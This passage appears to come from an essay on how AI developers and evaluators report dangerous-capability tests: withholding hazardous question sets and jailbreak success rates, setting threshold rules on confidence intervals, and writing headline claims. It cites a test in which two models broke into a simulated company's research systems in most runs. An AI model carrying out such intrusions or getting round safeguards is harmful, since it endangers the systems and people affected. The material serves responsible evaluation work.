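Some of this detail could help attackers. ISED advises evaluators to withhold hazardous question sets, methods for getting round safeguards, and enough of each test to keep it out of training data. It also suggests different versions for different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more sensitive details under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full findings to fix the problem. If a question set is too dangerous to publish, evaluators can still explain how they made and validated it.

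Few of the blanks in the proposed sentences require sensitive information. An attacker learns very little from "3 of 100 trials, safeguards off". But attackers could use success rates for particular jailbreaks to choose which one to try, so those rates belong in the version for the developer.

Company leaders and regulators may need a yes or a no, since a developer either releases a model or doesn't. They can get one from a frequency claim by fixing a rule in advance. Suppose a threshold counts as reached if the whole 95% interval is above 20%, and as not reached if the whole interval is below it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 would be a yes, and the institute's 3 of 100 a no. Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 would be neither, because its interval runs from 7% to 65%. The developer must also decide in advance what to do in that case, and for a serious harm it should probably apply the safeguards while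 it runs more trials. Choosing the 20% level is a judgment about acceptable risk that no statistical method can make.

Vague words for probability discard information. In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those that intelligence analysts use, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The forecasters' questions were easier to settle than the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, so developers shouldn't expect the same accuracy. The complaint about false precision is also strongest for probability claims, where one guessed input can change the answer tenfold. Developers can avoid false precision by giving a wide range and a separate statement of confidence.

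Most readers will still read only one sentence. Reuel and colleagues address this by showing the same record in a research view and a policy view, and by linking each summary score to the specific result behind it. A model report can similarly put a short headline above the full claim. For Zero Energy, the headline might be "Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company's research systems in 23 of 24 runs, with nobody responding to alerts." If a newspaper cut everything after the comma, its readers would still know that the company was simulated.
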